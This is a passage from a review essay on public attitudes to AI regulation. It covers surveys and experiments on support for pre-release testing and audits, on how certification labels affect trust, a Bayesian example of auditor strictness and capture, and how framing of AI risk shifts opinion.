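| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Brazilian respondents slightly favoured letting technology companies regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to earlier research in which people turned to private bodies where the state was poorly equipped to govern complex technology. Chinese respondents cared far more about having the government write the rules than about what the rules were for. People in an autocracy may hesitate to tell a survey company anything else, so this result may overstate their preference for government rules.

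Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans showed no clear preference. A verified agreement on advanced AI would need these two governments more than any others, and neither can cite this survey as evidence that its public prefers international rules. But respondents were choosing between national and international rules, and Americans with no preference between them may well support a treaty.

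Lundgren and Tallberg describe the preference for safety as holding in every country, but note that it is not statistically significant in China. In their supplement, it also falls just short of significance in India. One cause is the weighting of responses. People with little education made up only 5% of the Indian sample, and the survey company compensated by counting some respondents as heavily as 17 average ones, which makes the estimate unstable. Without weights, the preference is significant in both countries.

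Respondents seem to have formed their views on who should write the rules partly during the survey. They saw the three topics in random order, and their preference for government over companies was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics than on the first. Since the average was only about 3 points, the preference must have been close to zero on the first topic. The preference for safety did not shift in this way. Respondents had no clear preference between government and companies on workplace AI, but favoured government on AI in policing and war.

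People put more weight on safety if they saw AI as risky, thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would be more supportive of government authority. Bullock and colleagues similarly found that support for regulation is far more strongly associated with perceived risk than with demographics or politics.

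Elite respondents, by contrast, put less weight on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. Among the elite, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and the preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger. This could matter for adoption, because legislators, officials and company directors mostly come from this group.

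Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and it may partly reflect nationality. High earners, as the survey defined them, made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the American, British and German samples. The elite group therefore probably contains many Indians and Chinese. Safety counted least in India and China, and government authority counted most in China. Lundgren and Tallberg mention no adjustment for country in this test.

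The paper concludes that the American approach, which it describes as favouring innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is the least consistent with what the public wants, and that similar approaches may meet more resistance. The experiment did not test whether anyone would resist, and the ratings support a milder conclusion. On the 7-point scale, the least popular combination of features had an estimated rating of about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8, both on the supportive side of the neutral 4. People preferred one sort of regulation but were willing to accept the other.

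The experiment's main limitation as evidence on the acceptance of safety checks is that none of its features was a safety check. Someone who chose "people's safety" did not choose an audit, a pre-release test or an off switch, and may have been thinking of limits on facial recognition. The choice between government and companies was about who would develop the regulation, so it does not show who people want to do the testing. It also left out independent experts, whom Americans in the Gallup survey most preferred as testers. None of the proposals included a cost or a delay.

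With this method, researchers could vary who does the testing, the penalty, the cost and whether results are published, much as in the invented example above. Lundgren and Tallberg reasonably kept to three features so that people could follow the comparison, but as a result we don't know how much any particular check matters to respondents.

### The Maryland consultation

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks about specific checks only after a long briefing. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the questionnaire that 1,202 American adults answered between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The programme recruited them from opt-in online panels, and 7.9% of those it approached took part. According to its summary of the results, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefing and the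 arguments.

Participants first read about the benefits of AI and the worries about it. They then read a proposal for tests on new AI programs that would make decisions with a significant impact on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would check that each program followed regulations, protected data and had no unintended bias. A program that failed could not go into general use. Participants next judged ten arguments, which alternated between support and opposition:

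| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm in advance, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, since caution raises costs and slows innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | 84% | Industry moves faster than government and has already promised to test its products | 64% |
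| An AI program wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud | 84% | Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will fix problems | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests | 69% |

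After hearing ten arguments about testing, 79% of participants favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. The next proposal, which 78% supported, would let the government audit such programs once they were in use, or hire others to do so, and make companies fix any problems. The audit result is weaker evidence than the testing result because participants heard no separate arguments about audits, and those who had just sided with testing had little reason to judge audits differently.

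A third proposal would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program. It came with four arguments of its own, and 74% supported it. One argument in favour, which 78% found convincing, was that tests and audits cover only a program's outputs and can never cover all of them. This suggests that the public can understand the limits of testing, at least when they are explained in two sentences.

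Majorities found every argument convincing, including those against. Since 84% were convinced by the story of the false fraud accusations and 69% by the warning about political bias, at least half must have been convinced by both. Some of this is probably the same tendency to agree that inflates ordinary polls. It may also be real ambivalence, in which case the consultation provides evidence, which a plain poll cannot, that people still back a check after hearing objections they take seriously. The results also show that the objection a sponsor most needs to answer well is the fear of political bias in the tests, which convinced 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats.

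The survey did not test an argument that is influential in Washington, that regulation would stop the United States from becoming the dominant force in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published shortly before the survey, opposes regulation on these grounds, but none of the survey's five objections to testing mentions China or any other rival. Support for testing held up against those five objections, but the survey does not show how much support would remain if respondents had also seen this one.

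The questionnaire also had no "undecided" answer, but it asked participants to rate how acceptable they found each proposal on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". For testing, 70% of participants gave a score above 5, 15% gave exactly 5 and 15% gave a score below 5. Political independents were the least enthusiastic. Although 63% of them favoured the tests, only 52% scored the proposal above 5. They were also the most likely to have heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, at 46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

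Support has changed little since the Program for Public Consultation first asked in February 2024. *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, reports that first round. The programme's 2026 press release, *On Artificial Intelligence*, adds a national survey from February 2026, but does not specify whether participants heard the arguments before answering.

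| | February 2024 (3,610 registered voters) | July–August 2025 (1,202 adults) | February 2026 (2,509 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use, all | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Republicans | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| Democrats | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Government audits, all | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Republicans | 74% | 82% | 73% |
| Democrats | 82% | 78% | 77% |

Total support was stable, but support within each party changed. Between the first two rounds, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, Republican support for both checks rose by 8 points and Democratic support fell. People may be happier with government testing when their own party is in power, and there were also signs of this in the AI Policy Institute's figures. But Republican support had fallen back by February 2026, while Trump was still in office. The programme had also switched from registered voters to all adults after the first round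 and changed its panel supplier, so party loyalty is only one possible explanation.

The programme's later surveys come close to showing the effect of the briefing. Between 27 May and 25 June 2026, the programme polled 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground* (2026), briefly describes the AI programs concerned and then asks people whether they favour or oppose each proposal. Support for tests ranged from 71% to 85% across these places, compared with 79% in the consultation. Support for audits ranged from 58% to 77%, below the consultation's 78% in every state and district.

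A briefing may raise support for audits more than for tests because fewer people know what an audit of an AI program would involve. The comparison is loose, though, because the surveys took place almost a year apart in different places, some districts had only about 400 respondents, and national support for audits had already slipped to 74%. To measure the effect of the briefing, the programme would need to give it to a random half of one sample.

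The agreement between the parties in the state and district polls is unsurprising, because the programme chose the policies for those polls based on earlier surveys in which majorities of both parties had agreed.

These questions also concern a different product from most of the checks in this debate. A test for bias in hiring software has little in common with a test of whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon. The survey programme's questions about "large-scale" AI are more relevant to frontier developers. In 2024, 77% favoured an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect large-scale AI projects. In February 2026, 77% favoured a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. These results are consistent with the seven-country experiment, in which Americans showed no preference for international rules, since people can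 welcome a treaty without preferring it to a national law.

The consultation leaves out much of what happens in politics. Participants heard each side equally often, with no speaker named, and were not told what their party's leaders thought. Verasight's test with Bernie Sanders's name suggests that the speaker can matter. The consultation also did not measure how important the subject was to participants, who may have forgotten it by the next day. A legislator can learn from the Maryland figures whether she could defend a vote for testing to constituents who listened to her reasons, but not how many would listen.

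### Workshops and public deliberation

The Maryland survey took about 20 minutes, and participants could not ask questions or argue with one another, as they can in workshops. TechRound, a British technology news site, describes a series of workshops that Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran on Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises for social workers. Before the discussions, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process. After discussing and testing the tool, 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

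TechRound says support rose as participants came to understand how the tool worked and how it was reviewed. The two figures come from different questions, so comparing them can't establish a rise. Someone unhappy with social care might have welcomed the tool before the first workshop, and the 13% may only mean that almost any change looked attractive. It is plausible that the reviews helped to persuade people, which is relevant to safety checks, but participants learned about the reviews and the tool together, so either could have caused any change in their views.

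To measure a change in opinion, a deliberation would have to put the same questions, before and after, to participants and to a similar group who did not take part. The second group matters because news can shift opinion during a process that lasts weeks, as it might easily have done in the summer of 2026. There seems to be public demand for such events. In a separate Nesta survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 52% wanted the public involved before AI enters public services, while 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists.

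California's government is running a larger exercise, Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Its online questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July, and the state has since moved on to small-group discussions, which it intends to use in making policy. Because the subject is jobs, the discussions will reveal little about whether Californians would trust an auditor's report on a frontier model.

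## Whether audits and certificates raise trust

Supporters of audits often expect them to make people more confident in AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists greater public trust as a benefit of outside evaluation, along with confirming developers' claims and helping buyers choose. Nesta's workshops could not test whether audits raise trust, but an experimenter can by describing the same AI system to everyone and telling only some of them that it has passed a check.

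Since 2023, several teams have tested whether certificates raise trust in AI, mostly with imaginary hiring software, household gadgets or financial advisers. Certificates raised trust in some of these experiments and had no effect in others. Fewer researchers have studied the more important question of whether people trust a careful check more than a careless one.

### Why people lean on a checker

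In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, and how much they trusted the authorities responsible for them. Among people who knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities thought it less risky and more beneficial, but trust made little difference among people who knew a lot. By this theory, most people's view of an AI model should depend heavily on how much they trust whoever tested it.

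*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, also found that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI itself. For example, a patient may accept a diagnostic program because she trusts the health service. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, which can show that the two kinds of trust are correlated but not that one causes the other. If trust in institutions does carry over to AI, a government certificate may reassure only people who already trust the government. In the United States, polls find that fewer than half of adults trust the government to regulate AI.

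Trust in a checker may also be easier to lose than to gain. Paul Slovic, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), gave students invented news about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each item would change their trust. Bad news changed it more than good news did. Slovic pointed out that an accident is a definite event that people notice, while another year of safe operation is hardly news.

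In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, and that organisations learn to produce the records auditors look for. An auditor of an AI company could confirm that it has a policy on biological weapons and a committee that meets every month, without learning whether the model can help anyone build such a weapon. Such an audit would reassure the public while giving it very little information about the model's risks.

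### How much a pass should change a belief

How much an audit should reassure people depends on how often the auditor would pass a false claim. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and a legislator thinks this claim is 70% likely to be true. An auditor who passes 95% of true claims then passes this one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the legislator's new belief:

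P(true, given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *f*)

Here *f* is the share of false claims that the auditor passes. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 700 are true and 300 are false, and the auditor passes 665 of the true ones. A sloppy auditor who also passes 60% of the false claims adds 180, so 79% of the claims that pass are true. A strict auditor who passes only 10% of the false claims adds 30, so 96% of the claims that pass are true. The legislator's confidence in the claim should therefore rise from 70% by 9 percentage points after the sloppy audit and by 26 after the strict one.

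Now suppose she knows the auditor's methods are strict but thinks there is an even chance that the auditor has been captured, meaning that it serves the company it is supposed to check. A captured auditor would pass everything. She should then expect 97.5% of true claims and 55% of false ones to pass, so a pass raises her belief in a claim to only 81%.

| Auditor | Passes true claims | Passes false claims | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
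|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |
| Strict, with an even chance of capture | 97.5% | 55% | 81% | 11% |

Doubt about the auditor's independence removes nearly all the value of strict methods. A fail stays just as informative, because a captured auditor in this example never fails anyone. One published failure would therefore clear the auditor of suspicion, and later passes would again support 96% confidence. A strict auditor would pass ten similar claims in a row less than 3% of the time, so after such a run the legislator should put the chance of capture at about 97% and would learn almost nothing from an eleventh pass. Real capture is less obvious, since a captured auditor would probably fail someone unimportant occasionally to avoid suspicion.

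The example also suggests that Slovic's students were partly reasonable, because a single scandal can be stronger evidence about a checker than years of correct results. If the legislator learns that a claim the auditor passed was true, her estimate of the chance that the auditor is captured rises only from 50% to 51%, since either sort of auditor would have passed it. If she learns that the claim was false, her estimate jumps to 91%, and the auditor's next pass should raise her belief in a claim only from 70% to 72%.

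### What labels did in experiments

If people's trust were well calibrated, they would react very differently to the auditors in the table. Most experiments measure only whether a label raises trust. They can't show whether that trust is calibrated, because the AI system is fictional and nobody can say how much trust it deserves.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 laypeople and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census on age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as choosing music. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust the AI. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real certificate from a Swiss foundation, and rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label.

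Trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58, and trust in the low-stakes ones from 67 to 73. Willingness to use them rose by 8 and 5 points respectively. These are small to medium effects, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations. With the label, people still trusted AI in high-stakes uses less than they had trusted unlabelled AI in low-stakes ones. The gains may also be overstated, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and participants who had just spent several minutes answering questions about a certificate could guess the purpose of the second rating.

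*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with comparison groups. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, "MyJob", decided whom to invite for an interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it. Everyone then used 7-point scales to rate their "cognitive trust" (belief that the system was competent), their "affective trust" (belief that it cared about them and had integrity) and their intention to use such systems. The third experiment added a degree-admissions system and two that recommended music and series. The table gives the label's effect in points.

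| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages, mostly living in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited in the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | As above | Listing seven principles of trustworthy AI | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, recruited to match the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity | Listing the seven principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

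The label worked every time, but the size of its effect varied. The simple label had twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same imaginary system and recruitment method. The largest and most representative sample showed the smallest gains, even with the more detailed label, and its figures are the safest estimate of the effect.

Even those estimates may be a little high. In the third experiment, everyone read that some AI systems had earned a certificate, and the comparison group then read that their system "has not received a certification label". De Almeida and colleagues did this so that both groups would know certificates existed. But people seldom get such a notice in ordinary life, so part of the gap between the groups may be a penalty for the missing label rather than a reward for having one.

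The two studies differ on when labels help. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains for high-stakes uses in their Swiss survey, where high-stakes systems started much lower and so had more room to rise. In the British experiment, the labels' effect did not depend on whether the AI was choosing job applicants or songs.

### Experiments in which labels did nothing

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no further assurance. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, the German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third got an AI adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified for every possible input. The fourth got a human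 adviser.

Neither check raised trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, the unchecked AI scored 3.16, the certified one 3.06 and the verified one 3.04, differences small enough to be chance. People handed over about €51,700 on average to the unchecked AI, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the verified one, but these differences could also be chance. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although few of them could have followed it.

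Participants then learned how the investment had performed over five years. Half were told that they had gained 10% a year and half that they had lost 3% a year. The results changed their trust substantially, and mattered more to them than whether anyone had checked the adviser. Makers of robo-advisers can tolerate this because customers soon see how their money is doing. It is a bigger problem for audits of frontier developers, because audits that test whether a model can help with weapons are meant to identify the danger before there is any outcome to judge by.

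One explanation for why the labels failed is a "trust tipping point", above which a label no longer raises trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labelling, similarly suggests that labels do most for moderately trustworthy systems and least at either extreme. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this pattern for a perfectly rational person. A pass from the strict auditor raises a belief of 50% to 90%, but raises a belief of 95% only to 99%. The explanation does not fit the robo-adviser, though, because its average of about 3 on a 5-point scale left plenty of room to rise.

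The wording is a more likely cause. The certified adviser's description included a warning that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and the verified adviser's description included a warning that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues told people only what their label covered. If the warnings made the difference, labels that state their limits may reassure people less than labels that don't. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two experiments also differed in the product, the country and the issuer.

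A single word can imply more than a certificate supports. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not change how people judged particular driving scenarios, but it did lead them to rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

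### Who signs the certificate

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This roughly fits Siegrist and Cvetkovich's view that people use trust in institutions as a substitute for knowledge, which implies that who issues a certificate should matter more than what it says. Participants also understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most, so their limited understanding did not put them off.

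Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, compared several features of a certificate and found that the choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on perceived trustworthiness. The criteria and the frequency of certification had moderate effects, and self-certification had almost none. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the company's development process or management system. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must examine the whole company, because a rigorous test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. The audit that experts consider most complete may therefore persuade people less than a test of the product.

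Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, compared approval of different types of certifier among 404 British adults. Each person read that one type of body would test AI decisions against international standards, which were the same for every type. They then rated their approval of that body from 1 to 7 for eight decisions, including allocating social housing and reading medical scans.

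| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, declaring that it meets the standard | 4.17 |

Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain as a hard test because trust in government was lower there than in the other European countries they considered. The government scored significantly higher than the commercial certifier and the company, but not significantly higher than the non-governmental organisation. Its lead over commercial certifiers was clear for health and public safety but disappeared for finance and social services.

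The bottom two rows should worry anyone who plans to build a private auditing industry, because an outside firm won no more approval than a company certifying itself. But in Gallup's poll, far more Americans chose independent experts to test AI than chose the companies. People may like independence but doubt that a firm selling certificates has it. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest another explanation, that participants did not understand the difference between the two procedures. Their study measured approval of the certifier and did not show whether its certificate would make anyone trust the AI more.

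### More trust, or better-placed trust

A yes-or-no certificate gives people little chance to match their trust to a product's trustworthiness, while a graded label gives them more. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label indicating low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust, willingness to use the product and the price people put on it all rose with the grade. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a medium one.

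People can understand a rating scale, and a bad grade would warn them off. The experiment did not test whether they would notice a wrong grade, and they had no way to do so. Their trust followed the label, so it is calibrated only if the label is accurate. People gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt, so a company with a poor product would do better to leave it unlabelled if the law allowed.

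Seeing a certificate on one product can lower trust in another that lacks one. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, each participant rated two systems. Those who had seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no labels, and were also less willing to use it. Affective trust did not fall significantly. Distrusting uncertified systems would be reasonable if most good systems had certificates, because the lack of one would be evidence of a problem. While certificates are new and voluntary, this distrust mostly hurts companies that have not applied or are still waiting. De Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would make the effect worse.

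Calibration is easier to test when products differ in quality. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment with such products in a simulated market. Researchers varied how many of the AI systems were bad and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Hidden quality clearly hurt people's decisions about which systems to use, and even partial disclosure could improve them. This is encouraging for disclosure rules, but the market had no auditor, so the experiment could not show whether people would wrongly trust one.

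People also misread what a certificate covers. Tausch and colleagues cite research from the early days of online shopping, in which customers took a seal about a website's business and security practices as a sign that its products were good. The Digital Trust Label could cause similar mistakes. One of its four headings is "reliability", which requires a company to keep the service running, for instance, but a patient could easily think it means that the diagnosis is right. Another heading, "fair user interaction", matched the expectations of only 2 of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed. Some interviewees feared that a label without any measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred AI with a label but only 55% thought the label dealt with their concerns, so many people wanted a label without thinking it did so.

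OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarises research in which unreliable AI systems lost more trust if they had a certificate, because the certificate had raised people's expectations. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the result is plausible and fits Slovic's account. If it holds, regulators who hand out certificates freely to encourage the use of AI would cause a greater loss of trust when certified systems fail.

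None of these experiments concerned a frontier model. People deciding whether to use MyJob bear some of the risk, but they can look for a job elsewhere. If a general-purpose model helps someone make biological weapons, even people who never use it are at risk. It is an open question whether a certificate that the model has passed a test for such help would reassure them, and whether it should.

### Showing how deep an audit went

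The legislator in the Bayes example needs to know whether the audit was strict, and she can't learn that from a pass alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to try to give people outside the audit that information. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company. At the fourth level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

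The first level matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon, which would require auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so even the strictest audit now possible leaves some room for a company to mislead its auditor. The Singapore Consensus similarly describes a gap between the secure auditing arrangements that are possible and those that companies and auditors use.

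The levels would help a legislator tell a deep audit from a shallow one. They grade the auditor's access and the scope of the work, but not the share of false claims an audit would miss. That share is needed to apply Bayes' rule, and nobody can estimate it without a record of cases in which the truth later came out. The levels could also be misread. Pfeuffer's traffic lights rated the product, while an assurance level rates the examination, so a layperson who saw "level two" on a company's website might take it for a good mark even if the company had failed the audit. An experiment to test this would be cheap and should come before anyone prints the levels on a label.

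### Independence, and who pays for it

Brundage and colleagues include people from METR and Apollo Research, organisations that evaluate frontier models, although not every contributor endorses every claim. In explaining what weakens confidence in audits, they focus largely on the terms on which companies give evaluators access. Access usually depends on a private contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) add in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition tempts developers to overstate their systems' performance, and that trade secrets, privacy and security are the usual reasons for keeping outsiders from checking.

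Control over publication also lets a company shop for a favourable auditor. Suppose it can take a false claim to three strict auditors in turn and publish only a pass. Each has a 10% chance of passing the claim, so the company has a 27% chance of getting at least one certificate. If a legislator knew this could happen, a published pass should raise her confidence in the claim to about 90% instead of 96%. With ten auditors to try, the figure would drop to 78%, slightly lower than after a pass from one sloppy auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

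Payment is the hardest part to fix, because an auditor whose income depends on the companies it audits has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but do not settle on one. The laypeople interviewed in Switzerland shared this concern. They said that auditors should have no financial ties to the organisations they certify, and one thought that a non-governmental organisation with no stake in the result should run the scheme.

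The Bayes example suggests addressing auditor capture before improving tests. With an even chance of capture, a pass justifies 81% confidence in the claim. Perfect methods, under which an honest audit never passed a false claim, would raise that only to 82%. Keeping the same methods but cutting the chance of capture from 50% to 10% would raise it to 92%. These numbers are invented, and better tests would help more where nobody seriously suspects capture. But while people can reasonably think that the company controls the evaluator, spending on evaluation science does little to raise public confidence.

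Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, to do most of this work, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed. But commercial certifiers were among the least popular options in Blösser and Weihrauch's experiment. Approval may change with familiarity, and one hopeful sign is that the government had no lead in finance, where private auditors are long established. Government testers can also be captured, by politicians rather than companies, as some critics of the American testing centre fear.

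An accurate certificate can also become misleading as it ages. The Digital Trust Label lasts for three years, with two audits in that time. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Such a certificate would match the current product more closely, but it would lapse often, and people who took every lapse as a failure would lose trust in companies that had only released an update.

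## Experiments on messages about AI risk and regulation

Besides auditors' certificates, people encounter news stories about dangerous AI models, executives' warnings that rules will slow progress, and campaigners' appeals. A message experiment measures the effect of such material by showing it to a randomly chosen part of a sample, showing everyone else something different, and comparing the answers. Researchers have run only a few of these experiments on AI. Most measured worry about AI in general, and none seems to have measured whether a message changes support for an audit, a pre-release test or an off switch.

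### Human-like words and frightening articles

Journalists and companies often write that an AI model "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this language makes people overrate the technology, and that poor policy may follow. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 815 US adults between January and May 2026. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers. The excerpts were about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest videos and products. Some participants read a version full of human-like language, and the rest read the same content without it. For example, people read in the first version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the second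 that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether AI is good for society. On 12 of the 13 measures, the data fitted "no effect" of the choice of language better than "some effect", and the result for the last was inconclusive. For people who write about safety checks, content probably matters more than the choice of verbs, although participants read the text only once and years of exposure to such language might have a different effect.

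The remaining 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that it may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Hou and colleagues added this group to check that one reading session could change people's answers. Afterward, participants thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing can make it safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely under a change than under no change for the first result, and 37 times more likely for the second. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. Surprisingly, answers about humans losing control of AI did not clearly change.

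The drop in confidence suggests that frightening people may not win support for pre-release testing. Readers who now doubt that tests work may want stricter ones, or may decide that testing is pointless. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so we can't tell which reaction was more common.

The finding about testing is also less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered one set of questions on testing before reading and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the second set tended to draw lower answers, confidence would seem to fall even if the articles had no effect. Subtracting the change in the other four groups, who answered the same two sets, would remove this problem, but the analysis of the frightening articles used only the 97 people who read them. The question about AI's effect on society does not seem to have this weakness,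 because participants answered the same question before and after reading.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Cremaschi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it needs regulation. That is a correlation, like the link between perceived risk and support, so it doesn't show that telling people about a risk would change what they support.

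Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran two experiments that come closer to showing this, though neither concerned AI policy. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. In the experiment on science funding, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the experiment on protecting satellites from cyberattack, they imagined an attack disrupting their daily routine.

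Some of the other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of writing a personal story in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person who wrote a personal story gave a higher answer than about 69% of the comparison group.

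| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

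The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy support much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference because satellite security divides people less. Familiarity with the issue also seems to matter. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it did almost nothing among everyone else. The researchers also replaced two policy questions with seven sliders between the experiments, which left more room for opinions to rise, so some of the difference may come from better measurement.

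Audits of AI companies are more like satellite security than science funding, because few people know much about them and the parties are close together on them in polls. Personal stories might therefore raise support for audits, but nobody has tested this.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about which danger to mention first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise against leading with human extinction because they think it meets three psychological barriers. People tend to avoid or play down messages that remind them of death. They also underestimate compounding growth, so forecasts of AI that rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children instead, expecting public pressure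 over these to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction and increased only in August 2025, after press reports of suicides linked to AI.

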